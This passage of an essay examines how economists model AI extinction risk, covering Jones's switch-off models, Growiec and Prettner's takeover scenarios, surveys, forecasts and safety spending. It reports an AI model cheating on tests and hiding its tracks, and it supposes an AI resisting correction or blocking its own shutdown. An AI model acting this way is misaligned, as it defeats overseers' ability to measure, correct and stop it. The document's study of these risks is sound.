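METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the tests are reliable. METR instead judged Sol's abilities using other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It also notes that a test's prompts can affect how often a system cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

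The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubled every four months, that would be about a year and a half of progress. The lowest estimate is the natural one to use in a production function, which should count only wanted work. METR's usual method therefore applies a correction like θ before the number is used in any growth model. The highest estimate is closer to what Sol can achieve by any means, which matters more to someone worried about what such a system could do against its owners' wishes. A model with a single variable for capability can use only one of these estimates.

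The correction also covers only the cheating that METR detects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol tried to cover its tracks. METR's subsequent November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A later system that cheated just as often but hid it better would receive a longer time horizon, and a takeoff model fitted to that figure would show faster progress.

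## Adding a chance of extinction to a growth model

A modeller can add harm from AI to a growth model in two ways. A damage term reduces output, and the run continues with a smaller economy. A hazard rate is the probability per year of a catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet, and a catastrophe ends the run. The economists who have asked how much extinction risk from AI is worth taking use either hazard rates or a single chance, at the start of the run, that everyone dies.

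### Damage terms and hazard rates

The best-known damage term is in DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. In its 2016 version

output after damage = (1 − 0.00236 · w²) · Y

where w is warming in degrees Celsius and Y is output before damage. Three degrees of warming costs about 2% of output and six degrees about 8.5%. Even ten degrees would cost less than a quarter.

Robert Pindyck, in *Climate Change Policy* (2013), objected that functions like this have no theoretical or empirical foundation and give no information about a catastrophic outcome, which he thinks matters most. Martin Weitzman distrusted extrapolating from mild to extreme warming, and in 2012 proposed a steeper curve on which six degrees of warming destroys half of output. In 2009 he had argued that where evidence about extremes is thin, the harm from ever worse outcomes can grow faster than their probability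 shrinks. The expected loss then has no finite limit, and a calculation based on the most likely outcome is a poor guide.

Adding a damage term to *GATE*, which has none, would do little to represent extinction, because growth can make up for lost output but not for everyone's death. If a disaster halved output in an economy growing at 30% a year, output would return to its old level in under three years.

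With a constant hazard rate δ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−δt), so a 1% annual risk leaves a 67% chance of surviving 40 years. Adding this risk to the welfare integral that GATE's planner maximises would change the discount term from e^(−(β−g)t) to e^(−(β−g+δ)t). The planner would therefore behave exactly like one who was slightly more impatient, and would invest less in everything, including AI. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly concludes that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to invest in avoiding it.

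The simplest way to add disaster to GATE would therefore lower its growth forecast without helping anyone decide whether to build AI. To inform that decision, the model needs a risk that depends on how much AI people use.

### When to switch the AI off

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model of this kind in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that he published as a journal article in 2024. A society can switch on an advanced AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off. While the AI is on, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is an annual risk δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years of use (T is now a length of time)

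consumption is c = c₀ · e^(gT)

and the probability of survival is S = e^(−δT)

To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c for ever. With N people, a discount rate ρ, and u(c) for the utility of a year of life at consumption c, expected welfare is

EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

Death counts as zero. Differentiating with respect to T and setting the result to zero gives

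δ · u(c) = g · c · u′(c)

The left side is the expected loss from running the AI a little longer, and the right side is the gain from the extra growth. N and ρ have dropped out because they scale both sides equally. Dividing through gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because an extra year of a comfortable life is worth more to them while an extra dollar is worth less. The planner leaves the AI on until v(c) reaches g/δ.

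Jones calculates today's v from the value of a statistical life, which is the value people place on avoiding one expected death, inferred from how they trade money against small risks of dying. For example, if workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value is $10 million. The figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live is roughly the same, so a year of life is worth about $250,000. Dividing that by consumption per person, which is about $40,000 a year, gives a v of about 6.

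He sets g at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate. Suppose the annual risk is 1%. Another year of AI then brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is an expected loss of 6%. So the planner switches the AI on. At a 2% risk the expected loss is 12%, and the planner never switches it on.

How long the AI stays on depends on how fast v rises, and so on the shape of the utility function. Jones uses

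u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

where γ is risk aversion, which plays the same part as η in GATE, and the constant ū sets how much better life is than death. He chooses ū so that v is 6 at today's consumption, which he counts as 1. With log utility, v = 6 + log c, and for this to reach 10, log c has to be 4. Consumption therefore rises by a factor of e⁴, about 55, which takes 40 years. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57.

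| Risk aversion γ | Years of AI use at δ = 1% | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction | Years of use at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

With log utility, Jones's planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction at one level of risk, but does not use the technology at all if that level is doubled. Jones calls the two risk levels "completely made up" and says he wants to show what the answer depends on.

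The same formulas give an odder result for a safer AI. At an annual risk of 0.5%, the log planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts about an even chance of extinction, because the lower yearly risk makes it worth running the AI for so much longer. A planner with γ = 2 stops after 11 years, at a total risk of about 5%.

### Infinite consumption and longer lives

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's consumption and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth. A planner choosing between keeping today's consumption forever and gambling on infinite consumption would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

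Jones's second model lets people do better than that without AI. Consumption grows at 2% a year anyway, and society decides once whether to adopt an AI that raises growth permanently. Adoption carries a one-off probability of extinction, so the risk in this model is no longer a yearly rate. The highest acceptable probability is

p* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

where U is the discounted welfare of everyone alive in each future year. Suppose the AI delivers a singularity, which here means infinite consumption straight away. With γ = 2 the one in seven falls to one in fourteen, because ordinary growth would in time have brought people much of the way to the ceiling. Growth of 10% a year gives a cutoff nearly as high as the singularity does. As Jones puts it in Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), such growth "would be just as good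 as a singularity".

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Log utility has no ceiling, so a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics works with γ above 1. Studies of people's behavior also tend to put γ above 1, often at around 1.5. But they measure choices at ordinary levels of wealth, and whether utility has a ceiling depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a further doubt from the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines that no fortune could have bought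 a thousand years ago, so new products may raise the ceiling itself. An AI that invented such products would then be worth more risk than the table shows.

Longer lives raise the cutoffs far more than faster growth does. Jones supposes that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. His model discounts the future at 2% a year, half of which reflects mortality. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which raises the discounted total of future life by a third. A 25% risk of extinction exactly cancels that gain, since three-quarters of four-thirds is one. Jones describes extra years of life as "in the same units" as extinction, and unlike extra consumption, they do not run into the ceiling.

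A self-interested person with the same discount rate could do this calculation for their own life, so it doesn't depend entirely on a view about population. The planner's version does count extra people, however. Because the birth rate stays fixed, a lower death rate makes the population grow permanently faster. If the planner barely discounts the future and γ is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for a singularity without longer lives, but rises to 91% for one with longer lives.

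*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong author harsimony (2024), tests how much the acceptable extinction risk depends on the value placed on additional people. The acceptable risk is 30% in Jones's version and rises to 52% if AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. Making each additional person count for less reduces the 52% to 36% under one formula and 8% under another. harsimony also points out that a society that repeatedly accepts high risks will eventually destroy itself. Its chance of surviving five separate 30% risks is 17%.

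### Growth without AI, and pauses

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the AI is switched off, so the planner must choose between AI and stagnation. Houlden adds 2% annual growth during the years without AI and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth with AI and a 1% annual risk, the optimal period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. If γ is 2 and the discount rate is below 7%, the planner never switches the AI on. Jones's seemingly cautious result of 4.5 years of use therefore depends on assuming no growth without AI. If the AI brings 30% growth, the 2% growth without it makes little difference.

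Houlden then allows society to wait while researchers make the AI safer. One exercise assumes AI growth of 30% and a six-month pause that lowers the annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best it adds 3.27% to the discounted value of the future. In the other cases it lowers welfare, in some by about 0.4%, because it delays growth.

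The result changes if the planner can choose how long to pause and each year of waiting cuts the annual risk by 10% or 20%. One planner with low risk aversion waits 5 years, which lowers the annual risk to 0.6%. Another waits 13 years and lowers it to 0.27%. In Houlden's original table, the best choice with higher risk aversion was not to pause.

That last result was wrong. In August 2025 Houlden added a notice that the code had found a local optimum instead of the best overall answer. The corrected code finds that a pause is worthwhile in cases where the original table showed no pause. This makes more sense, because a planner who is too cautious to use the AI at today's risk gives up little by waiting for a safer one. Houlden left the old table in place, so anyone who cites the post for the claim that cautious societies should not pause is relying on the incorrect result.

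The exercise assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden says a pause would also need investment in safety research, which the model leaves out.

### Scenarios in which AI takes over

Jones's models give a probability of extinction without describing how AI would cause it. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner start from an AI takeover. In the version of April 2026, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, lay out four uncertain events: AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), it takes over the main decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human flourishing from the outset (p₃), or its goals start out right but it resists correction when they later turn out to be wrong (p₄). The chance of catastrophe is

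p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four to 50% gives 19%.

In these scenarios, only a takeover brings explosive growth, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The calculations use 1.75% annual growth without a takeover and up to 40% with one. People must therefore give up control to get the fastest growth, which is a worse trade-off than the one Jones describes, where the planner can switch the AI off whenever the risk stops being worthwhile.

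Unlike GATE and the Full Takeoff Model, the paper also includes misalignment in its equations. A well-aligned AI maximises the discounted utility of human consumption C, while a misaligned one maximises the discounted utility of something else. It may value a good that has nothing to do with people. It may value only part of what they need and spend nothing on breathable air, or it may value too much and produce bacteria that are useful for making energy but deadly to humans. In two further scenarios, the AI's goals look right, but in one it fails to recognise that the side effects of rapid growth are dangerous, and in the other it stops working after people have come to depend on it.

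Most of these end in extinction at some date, and the paper calculates how late that date would have to be, or how unlikely extinction would have to be, for a planner to want the AI anyway. These are the results with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate:

| Risk aversion | If extinction is certain, earliest acceptable date | If extinction would be immediate, highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
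| 0.7 | 20 years after takeover | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% |

(One passage in the paper prints 0.0028% where its table and its discussion give 0.28%.)

The paper's preferred value for risk aversion is 1.5, and the two entries in that row reflect the same fact. Utility is already so close to its ceiling that 30% growth adds only 0.28% to total welfare, so the planner will give up at most 0.28% of total welfare to get it. At a 3% discount rate, that is the share of welfare that comes after year 196.

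If the hazard instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never chooses the AI. If it rises towards a fixed maximum, the planner chooses the AI only when that maximum is no higher than about 0.009% a year.

The tiny tolerances come largely from how the paper values being alive. Its utility function is (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ), where C is consumption and θ is risk aversion. The function has the same form as GATE's, with no separate constant like Jones's ū. Utility is zero when C equals 1, which the paper interprets as bare subsistence. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. If American consumption is $40,000 a year, a life would be worth living on anything above about a dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

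Replacing that valuation with Jones's, while keeping growth, discounting and risk aversion the same, raises the acceptable probability of immediate extinction from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, but they vary risk aversion, growth and the discount rate while keeping the valuation fixed. Their conclusion that a planner would avoid AI unless it was "almost" completely safe depends on that valuation.

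They also calculate what people would pay to remove the danger. With log utility, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This result is more robust, since Jones's valuation gives a similar figure, about 80%. The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds, because the economy grows at 30% a year. Even after the payment, consumption would return to today's level within seven years.

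### One planner, a constant risk, and death at zero

All of these models have a single planner who decides for everyone. Under Jones's formula with γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption would accept 10% growth at any annual risk below 4%, while someone with twice the average would accept it only below about 0.8%. Jones expects people in poor countries to be more willing to gamble for this reason. He also assumes that everyone's consumption grows by the full 10%. Suppose instead that AI raised the consumption of a worker with average consumption by only 3% a year, and its owners took the rest. A 1% annual risk would then be as bad for the worker as losing 6% of consumption, which is twice the gain, but the owners might still go ahead.

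Growiec and Prettner think that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the choice, and that these people may be unusually willing to take risks or feel that competition forces them to. They treat their calculations with a risk aversion of 1 or less as partly representing these decision-makers. A result of 45% is then closer to a prediction of what such people would accept than to advice about what society should accept.

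The easiest assumption to relax is that the hazard is constant, since it could be higher or lower than the model assumes. Safety research might reduce it, a possibility Jones leaves out of the 2023 paper but takes up in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). More capable AI might also be more dangerous. AI might instead protect people from pandemics and asteroids, but Growiec and Prettner expect that protection to be worth little by comparison, since natural hazards alone would probably leave humanity a few hundred thousand years or more.

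The off switch seems to me a more serious problem than the constant rate. Jones's planner faces no further danger once the AI is switched off. That may be roughly right for an accident or misuse. But if the danger is an AI takeover, the AI might prevent people from switching it off, and then nobody can choose T.

The hazard rate, δ, also has no effect on how fast the economy grows before a disaster. In Jones's first model, consumption grows at 10% for as long as the AI runs, whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%. Changing δ affects how long the planner wants to use the AI and how likely people are to survive. Misalignment might well make AI less useful or divert some of its output long before a catastrophe, but changing δ does neither.

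Setting the utility of death to zero is mathematically harmless, because Jones then chooses ū to match what people pay to avoid dying. But those payments are for avoiding small risks to one person at a time, and he applies them to the risk of everyone dying at once. He notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse, because it also destroys everything the dead would have left to others.

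A little extra weight on extinction reverses his answer. If extinction is twice as bad as the deaths it consists of, the cost of a 1% annual risk rises from 6% to 12% of a year's consumption. That exceeds the 10% gain, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the shape of the utility function. The same is true for any multiple above about 1.7.

A utility of zero is also wrong for some catastrophes. People who had permanently lost control to AI systems might live comfortably, with utility well above zero, or so badly that their utility would be below zero. Growiec and Prettner count both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom, but their calculations give disempowerment the same value as death. GATE would also need a utility value for catastrophe if Epoch added a hazard rate. At present, adding a constant to its household's utility changes nothing, because the household always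 survives.

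## Where the probability of catastrophe comes from

Anyone who adds a hazard rate to a growth model has to choose a number for it, and Jones made his up. A modeller who wants a better number can survey researchers, hold a forecasting tournament, break the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one, or look for signs in financial markets that investors fear a catastrophe. Most of these sources give a total probability over some period, and some give no period, but the equations require an annual rate.

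### From a total probability to a yearly hazard

If p is the total probability of catastrophe over T years, the probability of survival, e^(−δT), must equal 1 − p. Solving for δ gives

δ = −ln(1 − p)/T

A 10% risk of catastrophe is a hazard of about 0.5% a year if it is spread over 20 years (−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, divided by 20), and about 2.1% a year if it is spread over 5. With 10% growth and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the planner in Jones's model never switches the AI on if the hazard is above 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. The planner would therefore switch the AI on if the 10% risk were spread over 20 years, but not if it were spread over 5. The decision changes at a little over six years.

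The period a risk estimate covers is easy to get wrong. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes the period to "this decade". A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.1% a year. If "this decade" means by the end of 2030, the same 10% is about 2.5% a year, and at that rate Jones's planner would leave the AI off.

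### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The main question on catastrophe is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part and the median answer to this question was 5%.

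The latest wave dates from December 2024, and its results were published in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. If the risk falls within ten years, the median implies a hazard of about 1.1% a year and the mean about 2%. A modeller could therefore reverse the planner's decision just by using the mean instead of the median.

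The ten-year period is an assumption, because the main question sets no time limit. Respondents may have had anything from the next decade to the next thousand years in mind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the project has used several wordings, one of which limits the question to the next 100 years. The median answer to that version in 2023 was also 5%, or about 0.05% a year.

Another version of the 2023 question was about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the figure for catastrophe from AI of any kind, although the narrower event cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap, but naming a cause probably also made the danger easier to imagine. Wording also affected the survey's forecasts of AI capabilities. In the latest wave, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042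 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. AI Impacts thinks the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since they now publish less at the venues it draws on. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that this doesn't contradict AI Impacts, since someone can think extinction is quite possible and still worry more about other things.

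Individual researchers' estimates vary even more. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That is a hazard rate of about 40% a year. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he considers his own figure absurdly high. Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in an interview series by Palisade Research, a non-profit that says its interviewees are not a representative sample.

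*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The models were trained on a great deal of text in which people say 10%, so their agreement probably just repeats that text and adds no independent evidence.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which later published *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly over a year or so, exchanged arguments and revised their estimates. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) cites, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months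 of discussion did little to close the gap. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their estimate seriously, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions over a century.

The institute's 2026 panel is more useful to a modeller because it gives probabilities for several dates and speeds of AI progress. Between May and June, the institute asked its panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the estimates for the same dates are 1%, 5% and 10%.

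The formula also works for the time between two dates, using the probability of surviving to each. It gives these approximate hazards per year:

| Period | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

These hazards come from separate medians, so they may not match any one expert's view. Rapid progress raises the hazard in every period, and the hazard in the rapid column falls by about half after 2050. A single constant δ could not represent either pattern.

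The panel's catastrophe also differs from the one in Jones's equations. Most of the population could survive the panel's version, and the economy could recover, so some cases would fit a damage term better than a hazard rate. But the panel's definition excludes a permanent AI takeover in which few people die.

Other definitions of catastrophe are looser still. IDM describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but losses of $100 billion, roughly 0.1% of a year's world output, were enough to count as one. A modeller therefore can't treat the 10% as a chance of extinction.

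### Carlsmith's chain of conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an acceptable cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands the strategic situation | 65% |
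| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. Growiec and Prettner calculate p(doom) in a similar way, but Carlsmith gives reasons for each probability, so a critic can accept some and dispute others.

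Small disagreements about each step also compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps and making the last one certain raises the total to nearly 13%, while subtracting ten points from every step lowers it to 1.6%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Critics of such chains say that people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the product. They also say that a chain leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

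Carlsmith's chain is useful for a growth model because its first two steps can be left out. Jones's hazard applies only while the AI is in use, but Carlsmith's 5% includes futures in which nobody can build the AI or has much reason to. Without those steps, the risk is about 10%, given that people can build the AI and have strong reason to. That risk should also be spread over a shorter period, because the danger begins only when the AI arrives. Estimates from surveys and tournaments may also cover years without danger. A 3% risk by 2100 is about 0.04% a year from 2022, but part of that period may pass before any system is dangerous.

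### What interest rates might show

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), look for an estimate in the prices of bonds. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the information investors have.) People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases lenders would demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In a standard model

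r = ρ + δ + γ · g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ the hazard rate, γ risk aversion and g the growth of consumption per person. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate without any risk of catastrophe is 3%. A hazard of 2.1% raises it to 5.1%. Growth of 10% with no hazard raises it to 11%.

In early 2023 the US government could borrow for 30 years at about 1.5% above inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from this that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction within that time, and that anyone who expected either should bet on higher rates.

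The formula adds growth and danger together, so a modeller could not work out from a higher rate which of the two investors expected. It also fits ordinary times poorly. Even with no impatience and no hazard, 2% growth and a γ of 1 imply a rate of 2%, which is above what the government was paying. Changes in rates might be more informative than their level, but central banks, government debt and ageing populations also move them. Expectations about AI could even push rates down, if workers who expected to lose their jobs saved more to own some of the capital that replaced them.

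Investors would also struggle to profit from a bet on extinction. An investor who expects it and sells long-term bonds short gains from being right only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the profit. And a hazard of 0.2% a year, roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply for rapid progress, would add only 0.2 percentage points to interest rates, too little to distinguish from other influences. The low rates therefore suggest only that investors did not share a view like Williams's.

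### Risks run once and risks run every year

Some dangers recur. As long as AI can help someone make a biological weapon, each year brings another chance that someone will try, and a constant hazard may describe that fairly well. Other dangers arise once, when AI reaches a new capability. Suppose the first system able to take over has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and would take over at once if it were. The chance of survival then drops to 90% on the first day and stays there, however long people go on using the system.

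Spreading that 10% over 20 years as a constant hazard makes it seem that the planner can roughly halve the risk by stopping after 10 years, but by then people have already faced all of it.

Jones's first model shows how much this matters. With a risk aversion of 2, a planner who believes that the 10% falls evenly over 5 years never switches the AI on. If it falls evenly over 20 years, the planner uses the AI for about ten and a half years and then stops, having run a total risk of about 5%. If all of it comes on the first day, the planner accepts it, because 10% is less than the one in seven that unlimited consumption is worth, and then never switches the AI off, because no danger remains. (If the economy would grow at 2% a year anyway, the limit is about one in fourteen, and the planner refuses.)

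There could also be a series of such thresholds. If each tenfold increase in effective compute carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, and effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, the hazard would be about 0.5% a year. Doubling that growth rate would double the yearly hazard, even though each tenfold increase would be no more dangerous than before. A constant δ cannot represent this because it does not depend on how fast AI improves.

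### Whether an invented number is better than none

Converted to a constant yearly rate, the estimates with a stated period differ by a factor of several thousand.

| Estimate | Total risk | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 median | 5% in 100 years | 0.05% |
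| Carlsmith's original estimate | 5% by 2070 | 0.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 experts, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
| Hubinger | over 10% in 10 years | over 1.1% |
| Williams, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% in 3 years | 40% |

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to such claims in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof. These forecasts are hard to score, because even if humanity survives the next ten years, a 10% estimate could have been right. Some of Carlsmith's steps are easier to check, since people would almost certainly notice if a misaligned system did a trillion dollars of damage.

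The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). When many people say 10%, the figure can look like a measurement that several of them have confirmed, even if they are mostly repeating one another.

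The argument for using a number anyway is that decisions about AI depend on the risk even if nobody estimates it, and leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero. Jones's second model doesn't require a number, and readers can compare its cutoffs with their own estimates.

Because these figures are so uncertain, it seems better for a modeller to try the whole range and report where the decision changes. An invented hazard is helpful when used this way, but it is worse than none when the modeller enters a single value and gets a precise-looking recommendation. The timing of the danger can matter as much as its size in Jones's first model, yet AI Impacts' main question does not cover timing.

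## Spending on safety inside a growth model

In the models described so far, people can accept a risk from AI or refuse it, but they can't pay to make it smaller. Jones adds this option in his 2025 paper on reducing AI's existential risk, where he studies what share of its output a society should give up to lower a single risk of extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner study how the risk changes over centuries as technology and wealth grow together.

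### Covid-19 and one person's sum

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones treats the lost output as the price of safety. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sum might be worth spending to reduce it. He admits the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier calculation, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

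The other argument uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. Someone facing a 1% risk of death should then be willing to pay up to

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to remove it. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the $10 million stands for 40 or so remaining years of life, and people can spread the payment over several years too. If the danger comes in 20 years, the sum is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person (Jones rounds it to 5%). If it comes in 10 years, the sum is $10,000 a year, or nearly 12%.

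The calculation counts only people alive now, so it applies even to someone who gives no weight to future generations. Its result is a maximum because it assumes that the spending removes the whole risk.

### How spending lowers the risk

Jones's model replaces that assumption with a function. A representative person has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of T years, either everyone dies or everyone lives on safely. The person chooses x to

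maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is utility now, V is the utility of the rest of life for those who survive, and β discounts it. The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−kx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and k measures how well the money works. Jones sets k by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent one entire year's GDP on the problem. He calls the fraction ξ.

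In his baseline, δ₀ is 1%, and both φ and ξ are one half. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so he assumes that the first $30 trillion would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the next $30 trillion would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5%. He varies these values rather than offering evidence for them, and it is hard to imagine what evidence there could be.

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
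|---|---|---|
| None (1% risk, ten years away) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 5 years away | 16.9% | 0.78% |
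| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Only the last row includes any weight on future generations. Better safety measures can raise or lower the recommended share. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of half, society can spend less and still be safer.

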